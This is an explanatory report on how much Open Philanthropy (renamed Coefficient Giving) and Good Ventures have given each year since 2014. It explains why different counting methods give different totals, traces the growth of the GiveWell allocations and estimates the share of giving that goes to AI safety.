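# How much Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures have given each year since 2014

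## Who gives the money and how a yearly total is counted

Open Philanthropy is an American organisation that researches possible grants and recommends them to wealthy donors. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Most of the grant money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. The grants support global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research, pandemic preparedness, work on risks from artificial intelligence and some smaller causes. Yearly giving has grown from tens of millions of dollars to over $1 billion.

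Published figures for the same year can differ a lot even when all of them are correct, because one writer may count what Open Philanthropy recommended and another what a foundation paid.

### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. GiveWell recommends charities with strong evidence behind them to donors of any size. In 2011 Tuna and Moskovitz were setting up Good Ventures and wanted advice on how to give away a fortune. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, their meeting with GiveWell led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project that could look into any cause anywhere in the world. Good Ventures has no staff of its own. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford University's philanthropy centre (Stanford PACS), Tuna said that she and Moskovitz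 partnered with GiveWell instead of hiring staff, and that they always wanted other donors to be able to use the research too.

GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 but remained legally part of GiveWell until 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that most staff by then worked on only one of the two projects, and that Open Philanthropy's more debatable work could have hurt GiveWell's reputation.

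The new body was a limited liability company (LLC), not a charity or a foundation. Karnofsky's reason was that a private foundation's staff would have had less freedom to work on opportunities outside ordinary tax-exempt charities, such as an earlier investment in Impossible Foods, a maker of plant-based meat. Choosing an LLC meant giving up a tax deduction on running costs. It also makes the money harder to count, because the LLC does not file the public tax forms that nonprofits file, although the nonprofits that pay the grants still do.

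The organisation dropped the word "Project" from its name in late 2019 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. For most of its history it had worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", in the words of Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), and outsiders tended to treat the two as one. By 2025 work for other donors had become a core part of its job, and its leadership wanted a name that reflected this. The organisation and GiveWell have separate finances and boards, as GiveWell (2017) explains, but Tuna still sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient Giving's.

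### Who decides and who pays

A staff member investigates a possible grant, typically for one to three months, and senior colleagues then decide whether to give it conditional approval. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the organisation next sends a formal recommendation to a funder, which runs its own legal checks and makes the final decision. The funder may be the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. The last two are public charities that host donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor suggests grants). The LLC that employs most of Coefficient Giving's staff recommends grants for others to pay, but this is not quite true of the whole group, which now also has a grantmaking arm, Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc.

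Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that legally "we're not a foundation". Tuna and Moskovitz control their own money, even if they listen closely to advice. However, over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been funded, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

The step between recommending and paying therefore hardly changes the size of a total, but it can change the year a grant is counted in and whose tax return it appears on. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits other than universities, and 76 days for foreign universities. At that pace, a grant to a foreign university that is approved after mid-October is paid in the next calendar year.

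### Four figures that pass for "the total"

The organisation's recent headline totals are for directed giving, which means all the grants it recommended or steered in a year, whichever donor paid. This is usually the largest of the counts based on actual grants, because it includes money from outside Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy says other donors supplied about 15% of the funds it "raised or directed" in 2024. That percentage may partly reflect money that had not yet reached any charity, because the organisation raised a pooled fund against lead poisoning that year, with $104 million to spend over four years.

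Readers can check the headline total by adding up the grants database, which publicly lists individual grants with their recipient, focus area, amount and award date. The sum will normally be lower than the headline total because Open Philanthropy generally left out grants that other donors paid for, partly to avoid taking credit for them. It called its list "almost totally redundant" with the one Good Ventures publishes.

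Some of Good Ventures' own grants are missing too. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* gives the reasons: a government might target the grantee, political opponents might use the information, or the grantee might want privacy. Other grants appear late because of a backlog, or because the grantee wants to announce them first. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says most entries will appear within a few months of the grant, so a total for last year calculated in January will probably be too low and will rise as more entries appear. Amounts can change too. In March 2023, Good Ventures updated the amount of a July 2022 grant, listed as *Evidence Action — In-Line Chlorination in Malawi*. Calculating a total also takes more work since Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, because each fund now has its own list instead of sharing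 one central database.

The figure for grants paid comes from Form 990-PF, the public return that a private foundation in the United States files each year. It covers the money that left the foundation in that tax year. Of the four figures, it is the most reliable record of cash, but it covers only the foundation's own payments. Good Ventures' return therefore leaves out any grant that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid from a donor-advised fund, even if Tuna and Moskovitz were the donors.

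Finally, commitments are public promises of future funding. They can exceed every other measure in a year with a big announcement, and they are the least reliable guide to what charities received. In November 2021, *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021) announced tentative plans to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommendations in each of the next two years. The stock market then fell, and the following July *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) set that year's sum at $350 million. A 2022 total based on the original plan would therefore have been $150 million too high. More recently, GiveWell reported that Coefficient Giving had committed to set aside $175 million in 2026 as a budget for later grants that GiveWell recommends.

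Multi-year grants widen the gaps further because the database records the full amount when the grant is awarded. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark*, a copy of the database entry, lists a single sum of $517,693 for a two-year grant to Cambridge in America for a test of how well AI agents handle data science.

### A $48.8 million grant that belongs to two years

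One large grant shows how much the counting method matters. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* lists $4.4 million to the charity Evidence Action for chlorinating water in Malawi and, directly below, $48.8 million "to the same program with funds from our 2021 allocation".

The wording is a little misleading because it suggests that all the money went to Malawi. Open Philanthropy's entry for the larger grant, of $48,823,039, describes a separate Evidence Action programme, Dispensers for Safe Water, which installs and refills chlorine dispensers near shared water points in rural Kenya, Malawi and Uganda.

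The "2021 allocation" was the $300 million that Open Philanthropy set aside in November 2021 for charities GiveWell recommended. Part of it went to named charities at once, and the rest stayed in reserve until GiveWell knew more about who needed it. Berger wrote that the grants would enter the database only as the money went out. GiveWell recommended the grant for the dispensers in January 2022. According to GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program*, the recommendation was for up to $64.7 million, of which $48.8 million was unconditional. The other $15.9 million was an exit grant, payable only if GiveWell ended its support and Evidence Action then decided to close the programme.

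| Way of counting | Year of the $48.8 million | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directed giving, as the annual reviews present it | 2021 | The review of 2021 lists the full $300 million |
| Database entries by award date | 2022 | GiveWell recommended the grant in January 2022 |
| Grants paid | 2022, or spread over later years | The money left after the recommendation |
| Commitments | 2021 | Open Philanthropy announced the $300 million that November |

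The top row is debatable. On a strict reading, a grant that GiveWell recommended in January 2022 counts toward directed giving for 2022. But in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger list the whole $300 million among the highlights of their 2021 recommendations, though they note that any remaining funds would follow GiveWell's future recommendations. Berger and Favaloro likewise wrote in July 2022 that Open Philanthropy had recommended $300 million of grants to GiveWell's picks "last year". The dispensers grant alone is about a sixth of that sum.

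GiveWell did its accounting in much the same way. In *Update on GiveWell's strategy*, a paper for the March 2022 board meeting, Arjmand (2022) counted the dispensers among the 2021 grants and estimated that GiveWell had used about $280 million of the $300 million. The November forecast had been far lower, with about $110 million left to roll over. GiveWell's metrics report for 2021 listed $304 million from Open Philanthropy as raised that year. Most of this money went straight to the charities, so adding GiveWell's total to Open Philanthropy's would count it twice.

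It is harder to tell which tax return includes the payment. The database entry doesn't list a payment schedule or the paying body, which could be Good Ventures or the host of a donor-advised fund. If the charity received everything in one transfer soon after the recommendation, the whole sum falls in 2022. But the grant covers three years of upkeep in Kenya and four in Malawi and Uganda, so it may have been paid in instalments, which would spread it across several returns.

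Mixing sources can therefore introduce errors into a yearly series. If the 2021 figure comes from the annual review and the 2022 figure from the database, the $48.8 million is counted twice. Using the database for 2021 and GiveWell's 2022 allocation for the following year leaves it out.

### One long grant and a false drop

Long grants can distort a series of yearly totals even when everyone agrees on the dates. For example, a foundation might award and pay $20 million in one-year grants every year. In the first year, it might also award a single charity $30 million, to be paid in three equal parts.

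| Invented figures, in $ millions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total by award date | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Total by money paid | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Counted by award date, giving fell by 60% in the second year, even though the charities received the same amount each year. If the foundation renews the long grant in year four, the total by award date returns to $50 million, again with no change in what the charities receive. A delay of a few weeks can also distort the totals by payment date. If the foundation had made the large award in mid-December and sent the first instalment in January, payments would have been $20 million in the first year and $30 million in each of the next three. With payments on time, both methods give $90 million over the three years, which is a good reason to look at several years together before calling any single one a boom or a slump.

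## Yearly totals and milestones the organisation has reported

Most of the headline totals for directed giving come from annual reviews, which the organisation's leaders publish early the following year, but the 2024 figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *Press Kit*. Nearly all the totals are rounded minimums, such as "over $200 million", so they can show a doubling but not a change of a few percent.

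| Year | Reported total | What the leaders had forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | | |
| 2019 | over $200 million | well over $100 million for six programmes, not counting GiveWell's charities |
| 2020 | over $200 million | over $200 million |
| 2021 | over $400 million (a year later, "roughly $400 million") | over $200 million |
| 2022 | over $650 million | roughly double 2021 |
| 2023 | over $750 million | over $700 million |
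| 2024 | over $640 million | |
| 2025 | over $1 billion | triple 2021, a target from early 2022 that Berger later dropped |

The cells for 2014 to 2018 are blank because headline figures are missing, though grants were made in those years. Grant records and tax returns are a better guide to that period. Giving in 2018 was probably close to the 2019 level, because Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* quotes a statement from the year before that Open Philanthropy would probably "avoid major growth in our total giving" for the time being.

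The reviews don't follow the calendar strictly either. The largest AI-related recommendation of 2019 funded the first five years of a Georgetown University think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but Open Philanthropy had already counted it in its review of 2018.

In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy had again recommended over $200 million in grants in 2020, and he expected a similar total for 2021. Open Philanthropy ended up recommending about twice that much in 2021.

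### A lower total in 2024

*Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) includes no total for 2024, although each of the five previous reviews did include a yearly total. A May 2025 version of the press kit lists "$640m+" across more than 800 grants, up from 311 grants in 2019.

Berger's next review, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), provides a check on this. He wrote that total giving had grown by over 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion. If the 2025 total was close to $1 billion, the 2024 total must have been below about $670 million ($1 billion ÷ 1.5). If the 2024 total matched the $750 million of 2023, the 2025 total must have exceeded $1.125 billion.

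The growth figure alone doesn't rule this out, since "over $1 billion" could mean $1.2 billion. But together with the press kit, it suggests that giving in 2024 was between $640 million and $670 million. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving* lists a figure of over $650 million, which is consistent with that range. Giving therefore probably fell by more than a tenth in 2024, though Berger's review mentioned no decline that year.

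The totals may not all cover the same money. The reviews up to 2022 describe grants that Open Philanthropy "recommended", while the recent figures are for money it "directed", including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025. If the earlier totals leave out some outside money, the table overstates the growth since then. Counting more outside money would have raised the 2024 total, so it can't explain that year's fall.

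### The growth plan of early 2022

In their review of 2021, Karnofsky and Berger said they aimed to roughly double giving in 2022 and triple it by 2025. From a base of roughly $400 million, that meant about $800 million in 2022 and $1.2 billion in 2025.

The 2022 total was over $650 million, by far the highest up to then but about $150 million short of the target. The $150 million cut to GiveWell's allocation that July could account for the entire shortfall, though the totals are too rounded to show an exact match.

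In his review of 2022, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy no longer had a definite goal for 2024 or 2025. He expected over $700 million in 2023, which turned out to be about right.

Giving probably didn't triple from its 2021 level by 2025, a target the organisation had abandoned two years earlier. Tripling would have meant giving $1.2 billion, almost 90% more than the press kit's figure for 2024, and Berger is unlikely to have described such an increase as "over 50%". Giving in 2025 more likely came fairly close to the target, at a little over 2.5 times the 2021 level.

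One large programme makes growth between 2022 and 2023 harder to measure. The Regranting Challenge gave $150 million to grantmaking programmes at other organisations, some of it from another donor, Lucinda Southworth. Berger listed it among 2022's achievements, but a year later he wrote that Open Philanthropy had completed it in 2023. If the whole sum is in the 2022 total, other giving rose by about half the next year, from $500 million to $750 million. If it is in the 2023 total, other giving fell slightly, from $650 million to $600 million.

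### Why the GiveWell allocation moves the total so much

The GiveWell allocation is the amount set aside each year for global health grants that GiveWell recommends. It has changed more than any other known part of the total. Subtracting it from the total gives a rough idea of how much everything else grew.

| Year | Reported total | For GiveWell's recommendations | Everything else, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
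| 2020 | over $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2021 | over $400 million | $300 million | $100 million |
| 2022 | over $650 million | $350 million | $300 million |
| 2024 | over $640 million | $87 million | $550 million |

The last column is approximate because it relies on rounded minimums, and the $87 million for 2024 is money directed to charities, not money set aside. Even so, the differences are large. The total doubled in 2021, almost entirely because GiveWell's allocation grew. Between 2022 and 2024 the total stayed about the same, but other giving grew by more than 80%.

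The table has no row for 2023 because the GiveWell figure for that year depends heavily on the counting method. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy committed $300 million over three years, an average of $100 million a year. But two grants that year for GiveWell-recommended work on malaria and vitamin A deficiency totalled $129 million, and some of this money may have come from earlier allocations.

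The three-year commitment might also help explain the drop in 2024. If Berger counted the whole $300 million in 2023, as he and Karnofsky had done with the 2021 allocation, the 2023 total includes grants that charities received in 2024 or later.

The allocation is so sensitive because the organisation holds its global health grants to a minimum standard of cost-effectiveness, which it calls its "bar". At a bar of 1,000x, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, this means saving a year of healthy life for about $100, or about $50 at a bar of 2,000x.

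Many global health programmes, including those GiveWell recommends, are close to the bar, so a small change in the bar affects whether many of them qualify. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks vary much more in estimated value, with some far above the bar and others far below, so a small change affects few of them.

The bar was about 1,000x in 2022 and early 2023 and had risen to roughly 2,100x by the October 2023 commitment. It fell to about 2,000x in December 2025 and back to 1,000x in July 2026. Each time the bar changed, the money for GiveWell's recommendations moved in the opposite direction.

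The December 2025 change brought the allocation for 2026 to $175 million, partly because of a slightly lower bar. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), GiveWell had also raised $307 million from other donors in 2024, well below its median projection of $421 million, which left more good programmes without funding. A more important reason was that Coefficient Giving had changed how it compares GiveWell's estimates with its own.

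The two teams use different methods, so Coefficient Giving multiplies GiveWell's estimates by a correction factor. It raised this factor from 1.18 to 1.6 after researchers from both sides assessed a new set of grants. It also gives health benefits 25% more weight than income benefits, and it now estimated that 77% of the benefits from GiveWell's grants came through health, up from 50%. The combined effect was:

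(1.6 ÷ 1.18) × [(0.77 × 1.25 + 0.23) ÷ (0.50 × 1.25 + 0.50)] ≈ 1.36 × 1.06 ≈ 1.44

GiveWell's recommendations therefore looked 44% better, even if the charities' work had not changed. The new factor of 1.6 is a compromise, because Coefficient Giving's grants scored about three times as high under its own methods as under GiveWell's. Since this comparison is so uncertain, the allocation that depends on it could easily change again.

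In the same announcement, the organisation said it expected GiveWell's recommendations to make up "a little over 10%" of its giving in 2026. This implies a planned total of somewhat less than $1.75 billion, far above the 2025 level.

### $4.5 billion in promises and $373.4 million in grants

On 23 July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Its main reason, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), was that it expected much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures and from other donors. It wanted to fund the cheapest ways of saving lives before more donors arrived, and to give charities time to hire staff and expand into new regions.

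The lower bar also strengthened the case for funding GiveWell's recommendations. Coefficient Giving's 1,000x corresponds to about 4.5 times the benchmark that GiveWell uses to compare programmes, but GiveWell was funding only programmes it rated at 6 times or more, so it was turning down some that Coefficient Giving considered good enough. Coefficient Giving can also give large sums to GiveWell's recommendations without much extra work for its own staff.

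Coefficient Giving described the increase as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state", but four months later it extended the surge by two years. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced commitments of $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. With the $1 billion for 2026, the total is $4.5 billion over three years, about four times what the organisation had committed to GiveWell's recommendations in the decade before.

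By 30 November 2026, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 GiveWell-recommended grants that year, worth about $373.4 million. This is more than the 2022 allocation, but 37% of the commitment for 2026 and 8% of the $4.5 billion. To grant the rest of the 2026 commitment within the year, the organisation would need to fund about $627 million in December.

GiveWell will more likely carry some of the money over, as it did in 2021. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it expected its total grantmaking for 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion. That total includes money from other donors, so even a $1 billion year would probably leave part of Coefficient Giving's commitment unspent.

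The commitments for 2027 and 2028 require much faster growth. GiveWell directed $427 million from all its donors in its 2025 reporting year (GiveWell, 2026), and the $1.5 billion for core grantmaking in 2027 is about 3.5 times as much. GiveWell has been preparing for this and has expanded its research team from 38 to 79 people in two years.

Until now, Coefficient Giving has funded charities directly on GiveWell's recommendation. It will give the $2 billion for malaria to GiveWell, which will make the grants itself, partly through a new partnership with the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. A large payment to GiveWell could therefore appear in Coefficient Giving's total for one year even if malaria programmes receive the money in the next.

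In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched a $165 million fund with other donors to help poorer countries adapt their health systems to falling aid (Coefficient Giving, 2026). The fund will recommend at least $130 million in grants over three years. In 2026, Coefficient Giving also promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that provides mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). The value of this equity will depend on how the investments perform.

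Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that future funding depends on the value of some very volatile assets, the share of them that donors give away soon, and the share of those donations that goes to global health. The organisation thinks this funding is as likely to be far larger than it expects as to be low or zero. It cut its plan for 2022 within eight months, so it could revise its later commitments too.

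### When giving passed $2, $3, $4 and $5 billion

The organisation also publishes a running total of its grants. Each date below is from the earliest known statement that giving had passed that milestone, so the milestone itself may have been passed earlier.

| Milestone | Earliest known statement | Whose money it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | None known, but the yearly totals pass it by the end of 2023 | All grants Open Philanthropy recommended |
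| $3 billion | July 2024, as $3.2 billion | Good Ventures' public grants |
| $4 billion | May 2025 | All recommended grants since 2011 |
| $5 billion | June 2026 | All directed grants since 2014 |

The date for $2 billion comes from adding up the yearly minimums for 2019 to 2023, which total $2.2 billion without counting earlier grants. The $3.2 billion figure appears in a copy of the Wikipedia article *Open Philanthropy* and covers only public grants that Good Ventures made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Including grants that Good Ventures chose not to publish would make the $3 billion date earlier.

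The press kit's $4 billion figure is plausible. The minimums for 2019 to 2024 add up to $2.84 billion, which leaves about $1.2 billion for the years before 2019, the first months of 2025 and the amounts lost to rounding.

The press kit's total of more than $4 billion includes every grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. Most of the money came from Tuna and Moskovitz, but a few of the grants had other donors. News reports sometimes treat the whole total as the couple's own giving, as in an Associated Press interview with Tuna, available in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising*.

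The totals on the website sometimes lagged behind the grants. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving — Total Funding Raised* shows that the homepage still said "over $4 billion" at the end of March 2026. By June, Coefficient Giving had updated this to over $5 billion. In mid-November, its press page put the total at over $8 billion, across more than 6,000 grants.

Grants alone seem unlikely to account for such a jump in about five months. Even if the June total was just under $6 billion, the difference is over $2 billion, roughly twice what the organisation gave in all of 2025. The June figure may have been out of date. The newer total might also include money the organisation has promised but not yet granted, such as the rest of the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. It probably doesn't include the additional $3.5 billion, which Coefficient Giving announced about two weeks later.

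## Grant-by-grant records and the share going to AI

Unlike the headline totals, records of individual grants show what the money was for. They also help with 2014 to 2018, the years without a published total.

### What the two databases contain

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures each kept a public list of grants. Open Philanthropy's list normally showed one focus area per grant, but a grant on Good Ventures' website can have more than one topic.

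Open Philanthropy's entries show 26 grants totaling about $30.0 million for 2014 and 31 grants totaling about $34.6 million for 2015. A single $25 million grant to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, makes up over 70% of the 2015 total.

The 2015 sum probably understates that year's giving. The main 2014 round of grants to GiveWell's charities is dated December, but the next big round is dated January 2016. Four grants that month totaled $44.4 million, more than all the grants dated 2015. Counting them in 2015 would raise that year's sum to $79 million.

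Leaving out other donors' grants mattered little while Good Ventures was almost the only donor. In Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, Berger wrote that the database offered "an increasingly inaccurate picture of our overall work" and that the organisation might retire it. The gap has grown since then, and even a complete list of Good Ventures' grants would miss about a fifth of the giving in 2025.

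Coefficient Giving says the separate fund lists that replaced the central database cover the "vast majority" of the grants each fund has made. Some entries now group several similar grants together, so the number of entries no longer equals the number of grants. The organisation also stopped writing a summary page for most grants in mid-2025, which makes it harder to tell what the newer ones are for. The new lists may include some money from other donors, which anyone who combines them with an old download could mistake for growth.

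Late publication is a bigger problem for recent years. In November 2025, the newest entry in Good Ventures' list was from February. A 2025 total calculated from the list then would have covered only January and February, and might have missed some grants from those months.

### What happened when outsiders added up the entries

Several people have tried to build yearly totals from these lists, mostly to track funding for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to help others. *Historical EA funding data* (Maule, 2022) combines public records from several funders in a spreadsheet. Maule sorted Open Philanthropy's 25 focus areas into broader causes by hand. About 20% of its money went to areas that didn't fit any of these causes, such as criminal justice reform. He left this money out of his summary figures, so his sums for Open Philanthropy are about a fifth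 too low to compare with its reported totals.

Maule also had to estimate the rest of 2022, since Open Philanthropy had published its grants only up to about June. In earlier years, grants from the first half of the year had made up 49% of the money, so he divided the published total by 0.49. For example, $100 million of published grants would become an estimate of $204 million for the year. This method works if the timing of grants is stable, but one very large award in the autumn would make the estimate far too low.

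Three years later, Rubens updated the tally in *Historical EA funding data* (2025) and at first concluded that funding had fallen steadily since 2022. He had removed grants that appeared in two funders' lists, converted everything to 2025 dollars and scaled up the incomplete data for 2025. Readers then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Rubens raised his figures for 2024 and 2025 and withdrew some of his conclusions, including that funding had steadily declined.

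Coefficient Giving reported that its giving grew by over 50% in 2025, which supports the correction. Rubens's new figures for 2024 and 2025 include grants that the database leaves out, so he warned against comparing them with his figures for earlier years. The conversion to 2025 dollars also makes the figures harder to compare with the reported totals, because a funder that gave the same number of dollars in 2022 and 2024 would appear to have cut its giving.

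*EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) presents a website that a script updates from the funders' own pages. Soon after the site went online in February 2026, a reader noticed that it had no Coefficient Giving grants after September 2025, although the farm animal welfare fund's page listed newer ones. Foerster fixed this within hours. The site saves a lot of manual work, but it can't include grants that the funders haven't published.

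From 2019 onwards, the organisation's own figures are a better source for yearly totals than any of these tallies. The grant entries are still the best public evidence for earlier years and for how the money is divided between causes.

### How much counts as AI

The narrowest common definition of AI giving covers only technical safety research, such as work on testing AI systems or making them follow their developers' intentions. A broader definition includes every AI-related grant, including those for policy and forecasting. The broadest also includes field-building (training, recruiting and supporting people who might work on these problems).

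Field-building is hard to count because much of it isn't specifically about AI. One of the largest entries in Open Philanthropy's field-building category is $23.2 million to the Effective Ventures Foundation for an event venue. Counting the whole category as AI giving would include the venue, but excluding the category would miss courses for AI safety researchers.

Counting only the grants labelled as AI can understate the AI total. Among the 20 newest entries in Good Ventures' list in November 2025, five have the label "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and total $5.4 million. Two others are plainly about AI but have only the general label "Global Catastrophic Risks": $1 million for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a training programme, and $18,309 for the Oxford AI Safety Initiative. Including them raises the AI total by 19%.

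Downloading the data can make this worse, because Open Philanthropy's spreadsheet kept only one label per grant. Some grants had two on the website, such as an AI forecasting tournament that Good Ventures funded in 2019. A reader of Maule's tally searched it for AI grants from the first eight months of 2022, found $1.8 million and concluded that another funder had given ten times as much. Maule replied that a single AI grant from that March, which the spreadsheet listed only under "Longtermism", was worth over $13 million.

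Estimates for 2024 vary widely. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) counts $46 million for technical AI safety, and $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building together. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives an outside estimate of $63.6 million for its AI safety funding that year. That is closer to the narrow definition, and using it for all AI-related giving would understate the total by more than $100 million.

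Longterm Wiki's entry on *Coefficient Giving* lists $336 million in AI safety grants for 2017 to 2024, about 12% of $2.8 billion in total giving. But Good Ventures' public grants had reached $3.2 billion by July 2024, so the tally probably stops earlier than labeled. The 12% is still a reasonable rough figure for the early years.

### The AI share through 2025

Open Philanthropy's first AI grant was $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute in August 2015, about 3% of the total grant money recorded for that year. Through 2022, about 30% of its funding went to what it then called its longtermist portfolio, according to Berger. AI's share was smaller, because the portfolio also covered pandemic preparedness and support for the effective altruism community. Berger wrote that a shortage of good opportunities had limited this spending more than a shortage of money.

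Grantmaking on catastrophic risks rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. Grants other than those GiveWell recommended came to roughly $300 million in 2022, so catastrophic-risk grants in 2019 were probably worth less than $45 million. The 2019 total may be low partly because Open Philanthropy counted its five-year grant to the Georgetown think tank toward 2018.

The growth then stopped for a while. Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen, and it had paused new commitments in this area until early 2023. It also raised its cost-effectiveness bar for these grants after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of the same causes. Berger wrote that catastrophic-risk grantmaking hadn't increased much in 2023 because Open Philanthropy had mostly expanded its staff that year. Total giving rose by about 15%, so the share for catastrophic risks may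 have fallen slightly.

The organisation's own figures allow a better estimate from 2024 on. The technical safety figures come from Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter, published in March 2026, and the broader figures come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | |
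| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Total giving | $640–670 million | over $1 billion | about $2 billion |
| Share for technical AI safety | about 7% | at most 16% | |
| Share on the broader definition | about 25% | at most 35% | about half |

The 2025 shares are maximums because the total was over $1 billion. If the total was $1.1 billion, technical safety received about 14%. The broader figures may leave out some grants for AI policy, in which case the share for all AI work was higher.

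Pandemic preparedness received another $30 million in 2024 and $65 million in 2025. Adding the broader AI figure brings the total for catastrophic risks to $198 million in 2024, or about 30% of all giving. That share was the same as the average through 2022, despite the public attention to AI after the release of ChatGPT. In 2025 it rose to as much as 42%.

In his review of 2024, Berger put that year's technical AI safety grants at roughly $50 million, slightly above the later figure of $46 million, and wrote that "that rate of spending was too slow". About half of the money had gone to tests of what AI agents can do. He said the pace was slow mainly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior staff and had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants. He thought it had also been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more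 productive.

To catch up, the technical team invited proposals in early 2025 and planned to spend at least $40 million on them within a few months. It made more than 200 technical safety grants that year. Berger said the call for proposals and a faster approval process helped the team more than triple its giving.

### A cautious forecast, then $352 million in one month

In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026". Staff time was scarce, and he preferred to spend some of it helping start new organisations that could use much larger grants in 2027 and 2028. Helping start an organisation takes far more work per dollar than renewing an existing grant.

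The warning was out of date within six months. By September, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2025. It had committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

One reason was that Coefficient Giving's leaders had come to expect very powerful AI sooner. They also expected new donors to enter the field and wanted charities to be ready to use the new money. The approval rules had changed too, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the organisation approved an initial $10 million for him to help set up an AI safety institute. In September it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety projects.

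Individual grants have become much larger. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million date from 2026. The largest for AI safety was $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported that Resolution started in June and announced the grant in early July. The grant is slightly more than Coefficient Giving gave to technical AI safety in all of 2025.

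However, Resolution may not receive the full amount. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million, almost a third of the total, that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. The base also includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, so adding those grants to Coefficient Giving's total would count the money twice.

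Multi-year awards distort the AI figures as well as the overall totals. In 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. Counting by award date adds the full $30 million to AI giving for 2017, instead of $10 million a year for three years.

The same thing will happen with the 2026 figures, on a larger scale. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might not be trustworthy, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, is to receive $68 million over three. The two grants add more than $138 million to the 2026 total if counted by award date, but about $58 million in each of the first two years if spread evenly over their terms.

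The estimate that AI will receive about half of all giving in 2026 depends on Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, which reported that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion that year. If the total included the full $1 billion promised to GiveWell's recommendations, then AI, GiveWell and the $150 million or more for pandemic preparedness would add up to at least $2.15 billion, and the AI share would be below 47%. But by the end of November, Coefficient Giving had granted only $373.4 million on GiveWell's recommendation, so half is the better estimate for grants actually made.

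### Does $2.03 billion for AI add up?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of groups that warn about AI, has published much larger sums. Fortune (2025) reported in November her estimate that a small group of donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. The donors included Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had cited her research to argue that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured.

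Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 figure for Coefficient Giving alone is about $2.03 billion. The published figures come close to this only if money for 2026 is included.

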